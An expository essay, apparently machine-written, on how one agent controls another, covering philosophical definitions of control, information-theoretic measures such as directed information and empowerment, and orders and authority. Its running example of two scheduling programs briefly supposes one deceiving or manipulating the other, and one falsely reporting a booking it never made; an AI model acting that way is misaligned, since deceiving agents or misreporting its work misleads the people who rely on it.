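# How One Agent Controls Another Through Instruction, Persuasion and Manipulation

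## What it means for one agent to control another

An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. People, animals and companies are agents, and on many accounts so are some computer programs. Agents often try to get other agents to do things. A manager gives an order, a shepherd whistles to a dog, an advertiser buys a page, and a blackmailer names a price. Each changes something the other agent can perceive and relies on that agent's own goals, beliefs and habits to produce the action, rather than moving its limbs or rewiring its brain. Philosophers, economists, psychologists, biologists and engineers study this kind of control, but they use its central terms differently.

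Suppose two scheduling programs, A and B, have to agree on a day for a meeting between their employers. A is trying to get B to accept Monday. B can accept Monday, accept another weekday or refuse to meet, and A has no access to B's code. A is the controller, the agent that tries to bring about a particular action or state in another agent, and B is the target. The channel is whatever the controller can vary and the target can perceive. Here it consists of messages, but it could also be rewards or the information on a screen. The baseline is what B would have done without A's attempt, which matters because B might have picked Monday anyway.

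### Three standpoints on agency

When B chooses among the free days in a calendar, it faces a first-person question, "What shall I do?" An engineer who reads B's logs and wonders whether the program pursues a goal at all asks a third-person question, "Is that system an agent?" A asks a second-person question, "How do I get this agent to do what I want?"

The biologist Michael Levin names the same three standpoints in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*. He equates the second-person standpoint with control, by which he means choosing the tools to tell a system to do something. His first-person standpoint covers more than the question of what to do, since it includes having an inner perspective and caring how things turn out. "Second-person" also has other uses. For example, the philosopher Stephen Darwall uses "second-person reasons" to mean reasons that one person gives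 another by making a demand with the authority to make it.

Third-person research still matters to a controller, because the signs that help observers recognise an agent also suggest how one might move it. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) emphasises two such signs: plasticity, the ability to reach a goal from different starting points, and persistence, the ability to reach it despite disturbances. A dung beetle with a fresh ball of dung clearly shows persistence. According to *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), it heads away from the pile on a set course and keeps to it over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand. Such an animal corrects for being pushed off course, so changing whatever it steers by should work much better than pushing it.

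The same holds for people, whose actions depend on what they intend. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) explains that we cite a person's intention to explain why they raised an arm because they would not have raised it without the intention, and with the intention they would also have raised it in similar circumstances. Highly specific brain states are too fine-grained to explain the action in this way. A controller can use the same kind of explanation. If B accepts whichever day it believes is the earliest one free, A can change B's answer by changing that belief, without knowing anything about the underlying code.

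### Dennett's definition, and three tests of it

Daniel Dennett's *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, defines a controller as something that can bring the thing it controls into whichever state the controller wants, within that thing's normal range. Russell (2005), in *Pessimists, Pollyannas, and the New Compatibilism*, identifies two conditions in Dennett's account. The controller must have desires about the other thing's states, and the other thing must have a variety of possible states. Dennett gives the example of an aeroplane. There are limits to what a pilot can do with it, but the pilot keeps control within those limits by predicting its future states well and leaving a margin for error.

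If a thermostat's dial runs from 5 to 30 degrees, anyone who can turn the dial can choose any setting in that range, so their control of the thermostat is complete, though over a very small set of states. Whether the thermostat controls the room is less clear, because Dennett's controller has desires. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) sets a weaker condition: control requires only a reference, which is a point or region of possible states that the system is set to reach or avoid. By that standard the thermostat does control the room, towards a goal that somebody else chose. Agents differ from mere control systems because they generate their own goals, whereas design or evolution fixes the goals of a control system.

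This engineering sense of control is close to regulation. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, observes that researchers regularly take control to aim at holding certain variables constant, and argues that this misunderstands even standard feedback mechanisms. It would certainly be a poor reading of Dennett, since on his account the owner of a thermostat with its dial stuck at 20 degrees has lost control of it, even if the room stays comfortable.

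A handler's control over a dog varies in at least two ways, with the number of states the handler can bring about and with how dependably each one follows the command. A dog that sits, lies down and comes when called meets the definition for those three states in the kitchen, but perhaps for none of them in a park full of squirrels. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, include reliability in their own definition, under which whoever is in control can choose goals that are realistically within reach and can then be counted on to reach them. They leave the required success rate to the context (an engineer might want equipment to run properly 95% of the time), but they exclude success by chance alone. They also exclude goals that would come about through inaction, such as the sun rising.

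A colleague has an enormous range of possible states, such as reading a draft today, reading it next week, refusing, complaining to the manager or resigning. Someone who can reliably get the draft read, and nothing else, controls only a small part of that range. Colleagues also have plans for themselves and for others. A contributor to Closed Loop compares people with a hammer, which its user can control perfectly because it has no needs or wants, and warns that treating a family member the same way is likely to end in conflict. Hardly anyone controls another person by Dennett's definition if it covers everything that person might do. The definition becomes useful when the set of states is specified. For example, A controls B's choice of day if A can get Monday when A wants Monday and Thursday when A wants Thursday. B accepting Monday once does not establish this, since B may accept Monday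 whatever A writes.

Some theorists reject the idea that one agent can control another. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who hold that an outside agent cannot instruct or command a system, only "perturb" it, and that the system's own organisation determines what happens next. Chin and colleagues reply that the alternatives these critics recommend, such as observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, come very close to control by constraints and incentives. This reply seems right for the second-person question. B's own processing always produces B's answer, but if A can predict which message will lead to which answer, A can still choose the outcome.

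### Influence, force, surroundings and help

Influence is much broader than control, since it covers any effect of one agent's behaviour on another's, wanted or not. If A writes such long messages that B takes an hour to process them, A has influenced B without controlling B. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, separates causation from control by comparing ballistic trajectories with remote control. Someone who throws a stone causes it to land where it does but cannot correct its flight after letting go, whereas a drone pilot can watch where the drone is heading and adjust its course. A can make similar adjustments in an exchange of messages, because A can read each reply before deciding what to send next.

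Russell sorts the imaginary villains of the free-will debate, which Dennett calls bogeymen, by whether they act on the victim's body or will. An invisible jailer or a puppeteer uses physical force on the body, so the victim's wishes and efforts make no difference. A hypnotist, or a neurosurgeon with electronic implants, works on the victim's will, and the victim then acts on it. Control through a channel resembles hypnosis because the target's own will produces the action. It differs from surgery because the controller doesn't directly alter the target's internal workings, as an engineer would by editing B's code so that it always answered "Monday".

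The computer scientist Nils Nilsson, in O'Reilly's *Communication among Agents*, divides the methods of intentionally influencing another agent into two classes. In the first, an agent knows how another reacts to changes it perceives in its surroundings, and makes the change that will produce the desired behaviour. Nilsson's example is putting a block in front of an agent that reactively stacks blocks. In the second, the agent tries to change the other's goals, its knowledge or beliefs, or its mechanism for selecting actions, most straightforwardly by "writing" on them directly.

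Messages fit awkwardly into this division. A sentence on a screen changes the surroundings, as the block does, but people usually send sentences to change what someone believes or wants. It may be more useful to ask whether a change works through the target's perception. The block does, because the stacking agent has to notice it. A locked door removes an option even for someone who has not noticed the lock, so it belongs with force. The sheepdog in *Behavioral Control* works through perception. The sheep tries to keep a certain apparent distance between the dog and a shoot of grass, and the dog steers the sheep, which does all its own walking, by moving to disturb that distance. The distance the sheep prefers also drifts over time, so the dog has to keep adjusting. One can judge the dog's control by how closely the sheep's path follows the one the dog is aiming for.

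Help is a harder case to separate from control, since a helper also acts on what another agent achieves. Bottazzi and Troquard, in *On Help and Interpersonal Control*, treat it as a weak form of control and state the difference in a logic of action. They write $E_a φ$ for "agent a brings it about that φ", where φ describes some state of affairs, and $A_b φ$ for "agent b tries to bring it about that φ". A typical case of strong interpersonal control is then

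$E_a E_b φ$

which means that a brings it about that b brings about φ. A getting B to accept Monday has this form. Successful help has the form

$E_a (A_b φ → φ)$

which means that a makes sure that, if b tries to bring about φ, then φ happens. Bottazzi and Troquard borrow an example from Elgesem, whose one-year-old son is learning to eat with a spoon. Sometimes the spoon reaches the boy's mouth. When it misses, his father puts the food in. The father guarantees the result of the attempt without making the boy attempt anything. An assistant A that was merely helpful would make sure that Monday worked if B tried to book it, and would leave the choice of day to B.

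Weak control can also hinder the agent being controlled. In another of their examples, a driver tries to change lanes in heavy traffic, and the driver alongside speeds up just enough to prevent it. The formula is the same except that the attempt now leads to "not φ". Here too, the controlled agent forms its own intention, and the controller determines only the outcome.

The boy with the spoon also shows a problem with baselines. When he feeds himself, his father is ready to step in, so the food would have reached his mouth anyway. If we considered only whether the outcome would have been different without the boy's action, we would wrongly conclude that he had done nothing. Similarly, A's message may have been what moved B even if A's employer was about to telephone and settle on Monday. Comparison with a baseline measures how much an attempt changed the outcome, but when there is a back-up,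 it can fail to identify who brought the outcome about.

Bottazzi and Troquard draw on a distinction by the philosopher John Martin Fischer, who imagines a faulty car that turns right whether the driver steers right or left. A driver who wants to go right, and does, has "guidance control" of the car but lacks "regulative control", because the car could not have gone the other way. Dennett's definition requires regulative control. If B says yes to Monday and to nothing else, A, like the driver, has only guidance control.

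### Four ways to get Monday, and a disputed fifth

A could use instruction, which means telling the target what to do and relying on its readiness to comply. For example, A writes "Book Monday at ten", and B does so because B's employer has configured it to follow requests from A's office. Persuasion changes what the target does by giving it information or arguments that it weighs for itself. A might truthfully point out that the only large meeting room is free on Monday, and B accepts after checking this against its employer's needs. Deception works by causing the target to believe something false, as when A tells B that B's employer has already agreed to Monday when it has not. Coercion works by threatening or imposing a penalty. A might warn that A's employer will drop the project unless B accepts.

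Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting or bypassing the target's reasoning, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. A might be manipulating B if A noticed that B tends to choose the first option in a list and put Monday first for that reason.

Medical ethicists use several of these words differently. *Paternalistic persuasion* explains that Faden and Beauchamp arrange forms of influence on a continuum, with coercion at the controlling end, persuasion at the non-controlling end and manipulation in between. They hold that persuasion does not control anyone, because the person comes to a belief through reason and freely accepts it. But on Dennett's definition, persuasion can be a form of control. If A knows B's calendar and priorities well enough to produce whichever answer it likes by choosing which true facts to mention, then A controls B's answer, however carefully B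 thinks. The two views are compatible because B can reason freely about facts that A has selected. Faden and Beauchamp are concerned with how much freedom the target keeps, while Dennett's definition concerns how much choice the controller has over the outcome.

Definitions of coercion also vary. Faden and Beauchamp require an irresistible threat, and the typology that *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* describes as dominant in bioethics goes further, requiring force that deprives a person of choice entirely. Those definitions suit a discussion of consent but are too narrow for a study of control, where we want to know how often threats fail. B can receive A's threat, weigh losing the project against the inconvenience of Monday, and still refuse.

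### Levin's axis of persuadability

Not every means of control works on every system. A clock, for example, cannot be coerced. Levin orders systems along an "axis of persuadability", according to the kind of tool that best changes their behaviour, and marks four representative points on it.

| System | Tool | What the controller has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clock | Rewiring the hardware | A great deal about how it works |
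| Simple homeostatic circuit, such as a thermostat | Resetting the goal | How to read and write the setpoint, but not how the system will reach it |
| Animal | Training by signals, rewards and punishments | What to reward and punish, but not how the animal changes its goals in response |
| Human being | Giving reasons | Which arguments the person can understand and will find moving |

The last entry in the right-hand column is an inference from Levin's description of people as able to understand and be moved by arguments; he states the other three himself. With each row down the table, the controller leaves more of the work to the target. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* illustrates this with a pigeon that has to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. In principle, someone could connect to individual neurons, read the visual signal, classify the video, and then drive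 other neurons until the bird walked to a button and pressed it. Levin does not expect anyone to manage this in our lifetimes. A trainer can get the same result with some food, without knowing anything about the bird's brain.

Levin insists that a system's place on the axis is an empirical question. Researchers have to try different ways of treating the system and see how much prediction and control each yields relative to the effort and knowledge it takes. They can't settle the matter in advance from what the system is made of or whether it evolved or was built. In the podcast interview, he gives the example of a doctor who wants a patient's cells to regrow a limb. The doctor might micromanage every molecular event, direct the stem cells, or find a high-level signal that prompts the tissue to build a limb without further instructions. Levin says that most of his field assumes the first kind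 of approach is the serious one, and that only experiments can show whether they are right. Another of his examples is gene regulatory networks, the sets of genes that switch one another on and off. Biologists have generally treated these networks as mechanisms to change by altering their parts, but computer models of them show several kinds of learning, which suggests that one might train them with a sequence of stimuli.

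A controller who underestimates a system's agency has to micromanage it, while one who overestimates it wastes effort, for example by attributing hopes to a thermostat. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* maintains that overestimating agency is no worse than underestimating it, but the examples don't show that this is always true. Trying to persuade a thermostat wastes an hour, whereas failing to notice that a tissue can be trained could be a large loss. In other cases, overestimating agency might be the worse mistake.

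The name "persuadability" is also slightly misleading, because the systems at the far end of the axis are not always the easiest to change. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* suggests otherwise when it describes persuadability as how much effort it takes to induce a system to a particular behaviour. A clock doesn't resist a competent repairer, but a stubborn person, at the opposite end of the axis where reasons are the right kind of tool, may reject every reason offered. Levin adds in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that influence at that end starts to run both ways. Molecular biologists are not changed by their molecules, but if A argues with a person, B, A has to be open to persuasion in turn, and B may influence A.

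The more serious objection is that the axis measures the observer's tools as much as the system. Training is the easiest way to direct a pigeon today because controlling its neurons directly is so difficult. If an implant made that easy, the pigeon would move towards the clock's end of the axis without having changed. Levin concedes much of this, since one of his core tenets is that estimates of a system's intelligence depend on the observer and reveal as much about the observer's limitations as about the system. But this means two laboratories with different equipment could place the same animal at different points on the axis and both be correct.

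If a controller moves a system by argument, the system must be able to respond to at least some arguments, whoever makes them. We learn much less from a failed attempt, because the cause may lie with the controller or the target. The controller's skill is the share of the control possible over a given target that the controller actually achieves. The target's susceptibility is how far its actions can change in response to what reaches it through the channel, and resistance is the opposite. Suppose A threatens B to get B to agree to meet on Monday, and B refuses. Perhaps no message would have worked, however skilful the controller. Or perhaps B would have agreed if A had mentioned the free meeting room, but A didn't think of it.

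## Measuring how far one agent's messages determine another's actions

To distinguish an unskilled controller from a resistant target, we have to measure how far the controller's messages determine the target's actions. The arithmetic is easier in a simpler example than the calendar one. Suppose A tosses a fair coin to decide whether to say "left" or "right" to B. B then turns in the direction A named with probability 0.9, and in the other direction otherwise. How far does A's word determine B's turn?

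Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded, answers such questions in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The general formula for the uncertainty, or entropy, of a variable Y is

$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$

Someone who hasn't heard A's word is uncertain by a full bit about B's turn, since left and right are equally likely. For someone who has heard it, the odds are nine to one, which the formula puts at about 0.47 bits. Mutual information is the difference, or how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another on average:

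$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$

With X for A's word and Y for B's turn, this comes to 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits.

If B complies only half the time, the word doesn't help predict the turn, and the mutual information is 0. If B complies with probability 0.1, it usually does the opposite of what A says, and the mutual information is again 0.53 bits. A can control this contrary B as well as the obedient one, but only if A knows that B is contrary. A can then say "right" to get a left turn and succeed nine times in ten. If A assumes that B is obedient and says "left" instead, A will fail nine times in ten.

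Suppose A knows only that B is either obedient or contrary, with equal odds. On average, B turns the way A says half the time, so A's first instruction carries no information about B's turn. But if B's disposition lasts, A can learn about it from B's response. After saying "left" and seeing B turn left, A can be 90% confident that B is obedient, and A's next instruction will succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

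### Which way the information flows

Mutual information is symmetric, meaning that B's turn provides as much information about A's word as the word does about the turn, so it can be high even when A only reacts to B. Suppose B turns at random and ignores A, while A announces whichever way B turned last. Over ten rounds, nine of A's words match B's preceding turn, so the two records share nine bits, although A has no effect on B. Permuter, Weissman and Goldsmith (2009), in *Finite State Channels With Time-Invariant Deterministic Feedback*, use the same case to show that mutual information is the wrong measure when a sender receives feedback, because it approaches one bit per round even though the channel cannot carry a message.

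Directed information, which James Massey defined in 1990 on the basis of earlier work by Hans Marko, avoids this error. It takes the rounds in order and counts only what A's words so far reveal about B's next turn beyond what B's own earlier turns reveal:

$I(X^n \to Y^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X^i; Y_i \mid Y^{i-1})$

Here $X^i$ is A's first i words, $Y_i$ is B's turn in round i, and $Y^{i-1}$ is all of B's earlier turns. When A only echoes B, every term in the sum is zero, because A's words repeat turns that the formula already accounts for.

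The nine shared bits still have to come from somewhere. Massey's conservation law, which Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, set out alongside his definition, divides them by direction:

$I(Y^{n-1} \to X^n) + I(X^n \to Y^n) = I(X^n; Y^n)$

In the echo case, all nine bits flow from B to A. In the original game, ten rounds with an obedient B produce 5.3 bits, all of which flow from A to B, because A's coin flips don't depend on what B does. The law also implies that directed information cannot exceed mutual information, and that the two are equal when no information flows back.

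Marko developed his measures to describe dialogue between people mathematically, and he tried them on two monkeys by treating each one's actions as a sequence of symbols. Tsur and colleagues report that he found two patterns. In "dictator" behaviour, one monkey's next action was harder to predict than the other's, given both monkeys' past actions, and that monkey also had more influence. In "hero" behaviour, the two were about equally hard to predict, but one still had more influence on the other.

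Directed information from A's messages to B's actions doesn't show that the messages caused the actions if we have only observed the exchange. Permuter (2008), in *Finite State Channels With and Without Feedback via Directed Information*, treats communication as a cause of an agent's actions if taking it into account changes the probabilities of the next action, given the actions before it. But messages can pass this test without affecting the actions. Suppose B's employer decides which way B turns each round by tossing a coin and tells A the result in advance, and A then announces it. A's words predict B's turns perfectly, and the directed information is one bit per round, but B would have turned the same way if A had stayed silent. An experimenter can rule out a common cause like this by choosing A's words at random.

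Real messages are longer than one word and rarely repeat, so researchers can't simply count how often each one precedes each response. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) addresses this with semantic transfer entropy, which uses language models to estimate how meaning flows from one communicator to another. Transfer entropy is related to directed information, but it has a limited memory and leaves out effects within a single time step. According to the paper, the method detected unequal influence between the parties in persuasion and argumentation. Hidden common causes remain a problem when the messages come from records of ordinary conversation.

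### Empowerment and plasticity

The information that A sends depends on A's habits as well as B's. To find out how much B would let through, we need the maximum over every way A could choose its words, which is called the channel's capacity. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, turned capacity into a measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. An agent's empowerment is the most information it could pass from a sequence of n actions to its own sensors just afterwards:

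$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n})$

$A^n$ is the sequence of actions starting at time t, and $S_{t+n}$ is what the agent senses n steps later. One inspiration for empowerment was the board game Othello, in which players do better on average when they have more moves available. But empowerment counts only differences that the agent can perceive, so if A can't see or otherwise learn which way B turns, A has no empowerment over B, even if B always obeys.

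The formula assumes that the agent fixes all n actions in advance. Philippe Capdepuy later let the agent react as it goes along, which meant replacing mutual information with directed information. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, write his version as

$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{\lambda} I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n})$

where O stands for the agent's observations and λ for its way of choosing actions, including ways that respond to earlier observations. Reacting doesn't always help. Shannon showed that feedback leaves capacity unchanged when a channel treats every symbol in the same way, whatever came before. If A already knows that B complies nine times in ten and always will, watching B's turns can't raise the 0.53 bits. Watching pays when B's responses vary with some condition that A can discover. Klyubin and colleagues make the related point that knowing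 the state of a channel can increase its capacity, as knowing that B is contrary does here.

Empowerment measures potential control, which an agent may never use. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) emphasises that the behaviour that achieves the maximum is a way to score the agent's situation. It doesn't predict what the agent will do. In the left-right game, tossing a fair coin achieves the maximum, but few real controllers want left and right equally often.

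Plasticity runs in the opposite direction. Abel and colleagues define it as the most that an agent's observations can influence its actions:

$\mathfrak{P} = \max_{e} I(O \to A)$

The maximum is over a chosen set of environments, e. An agent has zero plasticity if it always does the same thing, or if its actions depend only on its own earlier actions or on how many steps have passed. (Levin uses "plasticity" in a different sense.)

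Their main result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. In their formalism, an agent is a rule that turns a history of actions and observations into the next action, and an environment is a rule that turns such a history into the next observation. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" therefore turns an agent into an environment and vice versa, so the equality follows from the definitions rather than from any finding about how agents behave. It is still useful because an agent's environment can be another agent. In their example, Alice and Bob play poker, and each player's actions are the other's observations, so Alice's plasticity equals Bob's empowerment. More chips let Alice place more bets, which increases both her empowerment and how much her play can influence Bob.

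This means that a controller's empowerment over a target equals the target's plasticity to the controller. If B's turns don't depend on A's words, A has no empowerment over B, however well A chooses its words. Abel and colleagues also speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. If they are right, no agent can be completely immune to influence.

A target can have high plasticity without learning. For example, B may respond to A's messages by reflex and be unchanged afterwards. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) therefore pairs plasticity with a direct measure of learning, such as how much the agent's internal parameters change between steps.

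### Why an agent's own plasticity and empowerment conflict

Each round of the left-right game can add at most one bit to the information that A's and B's records share. If B complied perfectly, A would supply the whole bit and would get no new information from B's turn. When B complies nine times in ten, 0.53 bits flow from A to B, which leaves at most 0.47 for the other direction. More generally, Abel and colleagues use their extension of the conservation law to show that an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same stretch of time can't together exceed what the exchange of actions and observations can carry. In extreme cases, when one is at its maximum, the other must be zero.

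They illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each containing a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light switches at random, so the mouse has no control and receives the most new information. The lever works more often in each room to the right, until in the last one the mouse controls the light completely and learns nothing from it. Similarly, the more fully a controller dictates B's responses, the less it can learn about B from them.

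The conflict also appears when a program optimises for plasticity alone. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, ran such a program in a tiny world with two states and two actions, and it settled on a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. The agent always took one action in the first state and the other in the second, so its action added no information for anyone who already knew the state. The policy with the most empowerment was partly random, choosing evenly between the actions in one state and in a ratio of two to one in the other. In a larger world with two rooms, the plasticity-seeking agent headed for the room where every move landed it on a random square. This supports the warning about reflexes, since an agent can score highly on plasticity by reacting to noise from which it can learn nothing.

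The limit need not restrict a controller much in practice, because it applies only to a single stretch of time. A can spend the first few rounds finding out whether B is contrary and the remaining rounds steering it. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) gives three ways for an agent to have both evidence and influence: a wider interface, separate channels for the two directions, or keeping the relevant information inside the agent.

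### Success and the baseline

Suppose A wants B to turn left every time and always says "left". B complies nine times in ten, yet A transmits no information, because a word that never varies can't reduce anyone's uncertainty. Similarly, Abel and colleagues note that under their definition, an agent's plasticity is zero in every deterministic environment. From the agent's point of view, such an environment could not have unfolded differently, so there is no variation for the agent's actions to reflect.

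A controller can also vary its words a great deal and still score zero. If a fixed rule determines each of A's words from B's earlier turns, A's words add no information to B's own record, so the directed information from A to B is zero even if the rule controls B well. This would be true of a sheepdog that always drives sheep to the same pen and always responds to the same movement of the flock in the same way. One solution is to give A a new, randomly chosen goal in each trial and measure how closely B's actions follow the goals. This is also a good test of control in Dennett's sense.

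None of this tells us whether A gets what it wants. The contrary B absorbs 0.53 bits from a controller who wrongly believes it to be obedient, and that controller fails nine times in ten. We therefore need a second measure, the rise in the wanted action over the baseline:

$\text{rise} = P(\text{wanted action} \mid \text{attempt}) - P(\text{wanted action} \mid \text{no attempt})$

| How B behaves | What A wants and says | Bits per round | Wanted turns | Baseline | Rise, in points |
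|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies 90% of the time | Wants each turn equally often and says so | 0.53 | 90% | 50% | +40 |
| Ignores A and turns at random | Wants each turn equally often and says so | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Complies 10% of the time | Wants each turn equally often and says so | 0.53 | 10% | 50% | −40 |
| Complies 10% of the time | Wants each turn equally often and says the opposite | 0.53 | 90% | 50% | +40 |
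| Complies 90% of the time | Always wants left and says "left" | 0 | 90% | 50% | +40 |
| Ignores A and turns left 90% of the time | Always wants left and says "left" | 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The last two rows would produce identical records, in which A says "left" in every round and B turns left in nine rounds out of ten. Only trials in which A says nothing can show whether B is obeying or just prefers turning left.

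Comparing a message with silence may not show whether its content mattered, because B might turn left at any sound, including "banana". *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), an audit of messages between AI agents, tests the receiver with four inputs: the sender's message about the current problem, the sender's message about a different problem, a message the receiver generated itself, and no message. If a message about a different problem helps just as much, the benefit doesn't come from information about the current problem. If the receiver's own message helps just as much, the receiver didn't need a separate sender. The audit also checks whether an analyst can tell from a message whether the sender's answer was correct. If so, the message contains this information, but the receiver may not use it.

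### Susceptibility as a ceiling and skill as a share

Capacity depends only on how the target responds to each possible message, whereas the information actually sent depends on the controller too. The same separation works for success. Let b be the baseline, p the rate at which a particular controller gets the wanted action, and p* the best rate that any controller could achieve with this target through this channel. The target's susceptibility to being moved towards that action is p* − b, and the controller's skill is the share of it that the controller achieves:

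$\text{skill} = \dfrac{p - b}{p^* - b}$

The obedient B and the contrary B both have a susceptibility of 0.4, because the right word produces either turn nine times in ten and the baseline is one half. A controller who always picks the right word has a skill of 1. One who picks it three times in four succeeds 70% of the time, which is 0.2 above the baseline and gives a skill of 0.5. A controller who mistakes the contrary B for an obedient one has a skill of −1 and would succeed more often by saying nothing. If B ignores A altogether, susceptibility is zero and skill is undefined, so we can't infer A's skill from the failure.

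The share of the capacity that a controller uses is a poor measure of its skill. A controller that wants left nine times in ten, and always tells the obedient B which direction it wants, sends only 0.21 of the possible 0.53 bits but gets its way as often as any controller could. Bits are better for describing the target's range. Suppose B can turn in four directions, complies nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Its capacity is about 1.37 bits, compared with 0.53 for the B that only turns left or right, even though both obey equally often. A full description of susceptibility therefore needs both the largest possible rise for each action and the capacity, which reflects how many actions a controller can select among and how dependably.

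A target can have a low ceiling without being stubborn. If B already turns left 95% of the time, nobody can raise that by more than five percentage points, however readily B takes instructions. Getting the same B to turn right might be easy, so susceptibility has to be stated for a particular action. Skill also depends on the target. Saying what one wants is the best possible strategy with the obedient B and the worst with the contrary one. Models that give each agent a single skill or resistance score leave out this difference.

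Other controllers can also lower the limit on how far A's messages determine B's actions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the actions of other agents as interference, which reduces each agent's capacity to influence its own future. Something similar happens if a second controller, C, also shouts "left" or "right" at random and B listens to C half the time. B is still 90% likely to obey whichever controller it listens to, but its action now matches A's word only 70% of the time, so A's 0.53 bits fall to 0.12.

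p* is the hardest quantity to find, because nobody can try every possible message. The best controller tested so far gives only a lower limit. If that controller raised the success rate from a baseline of 50% to 70%, we would give it a skill of 1, but we would have to lower that to 0.5 if somebody later found a message that worked 90% of the time. Estimates of capacity from recorded behaviour have the same weakness, because they can't show the effect of a message that the agent never sent. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) describes one such method, which converts the text of an AI agent's observations and actions into compact numerical form and estimates the mutual information between them.

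## Instruction: getting a target to act by telling it to

When B was obedient, A's best strategy in the left-right game was to say which way it wanted B to turn. If B is ready to do as A says, A doesn't have to know what B believes or find an argument that will persuade it. But B's readiness isn't enough for an instruction to work. Suppose the two programs are arranging a meeting again, and A sends B the message "Book Monday at ten". B has to receive the message, understand it, accept that A is entitled to give such instructions, be able to make the booking, and then make it.

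| Stage | How it can fail | What A could try |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | The message lands in a spam folder | Sending it again by another route |
| Understanding | B books ten o'clock in the wrong time zone | Rewording it |
| Accepting A's standing | B takes instructions only from its employer | Having the employer give the instruction |
| Being able | B can read the calendar but can't change it | Getting B permission |
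| Doing | B reports a booking that it never made | Checking the calendar |

If each of the five stages succeeds 95% of the time once the earlier ones have, the instruction works only about 77% of the time ($0.95^5$). A can't tell from an empty calendar which stage failed, and sending the same message again helps only if B didn't hear the first one. If the instruction failed because A gave an ambiguous time, that counts against A's skill, because a clearer message would have worked. If B has no permission to change the calendar, no message to B would have worked, so B's susceptibility is zero for that action.

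### Orders as reasons

Philosophers of language would call A's message a directive, a speech act meant to get the hearer to do something. Requests, orders, invitations and pleas are all directives. J. L. Austin, who founded speech-act theory, distinguished what a speaker does in saying something from the effects of saying it. A has given an order once B understands the message as one, but A controls B only if the order also gets B to make the booking.

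John Searle set out the conditions for a proper request. The hearer must be able to do the thing, and it must not be obvious to both parties that the hearer would do it anyway. The speaker must want the thing done, and the words must count as an attempt to get the hearer to do it. An order also requires the speaker to have authority over the hearer. The table above includes ability and authority. The condition about what the hearer would do anyway concerns the baseline, since ordering B to accept Monday is pointless if B is plainly about to accept it.

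The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained what authority adds. Someone who gives a command, he argued, intends it to be a "content-independent" reason, meaning that the hearer should act on it because the commander gave it, whatever it happens to require. If A tells B about the free meeting room, B has a reason to accept Monday and no other day. If B accepts A's authority over the calendar, A can get Monday by saying "Monday" and Thursday by saying "Thursday". Authority therefore suits a controller in Dennett's sense, who needs to be able to choose among several outcomes. (A robber's orders also work whatever they require, but because of the threat behind them.)

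Hart added that a command is meant to cut short the hearer's own weighing of the merits. Joseph Raz developed this into the idea of an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Suppose a manager tells an employee to buy from one supplier, and the employee thinks another is slightly better. If the order were just one more consideration, the employee might weigh it and still choose the other supplier. On Raz's account, the order replaces the considerations that the manager was supposed to weigh. Raz holds that authority is legitimate when people do better by their own reasons if they follow its directives than if they decide for themselves, so it can be rational to obey against one's own judgement. The employee can still think about the merits, and an order outside the manager's remit does not have this force.

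A controller needs only the kind of authority the target accepts, whether or not it is legitimate. For example, B may book Monday for an impostor as readily as for A.

### Darwall on demands and steering

Stephen Darwall, whose second-person reasons came up earlier, thinks legitimate demands differ in kind from attempts to steer someone. In one of his examples, someone is standing on your foot. You could try to show them that you are in pain and hope they care about ending it. That would give them a reason they might have noticed without your help. Or you could demand that they move, because you are entitled to decide who stands on your foot. The demand gives them a reason that depends on your authority to make it and on their being answerable to you. It also treats them as a free agent who can recognise the demand and act for that reason, which Darwall regards as a form of respect. Getting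 them to move by pretending to see a banknote on the floor would not show that respect.

Darwall's view also conflicts with Raz's. I might act more in line with my own reasons if I followed a financial expert's directions, but that wouldn't give the expert standing to demand that I save more, or to blame me if I didn't. Darwall thinks authority requires that standing.

The same words can both make a legitimate demand and steer someone. A manager may be entitled to ask for a report by Friday, and may also know that asking first thing on Monday works best. If an employee objects that the data won't arrive until next week, a manager who is making a legitimate demand has to answer the objection or drop the demand, while one who cares only about getting the report can try whatever message might work next. Measures of control can't distinguish these managers, since both may get the same number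 of reports.

### Milgram's experiments

The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the most famous experiments on orders at Yale in 1961 and 1962. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* describes the design. The experimenter told each participant, the "teacher", to test a "learner" on pairs of words and give him a stronger electric shock after each mistake. The learner was Milgram's accomplice and the shocks were fake. In the standard version, the teacher heard the learner's recorded protests from another room. The experimenter stayed with the teacher and used scripted prods if the teacher hesitated. Milgram counted participants as obedient if they continued to 450 volts.

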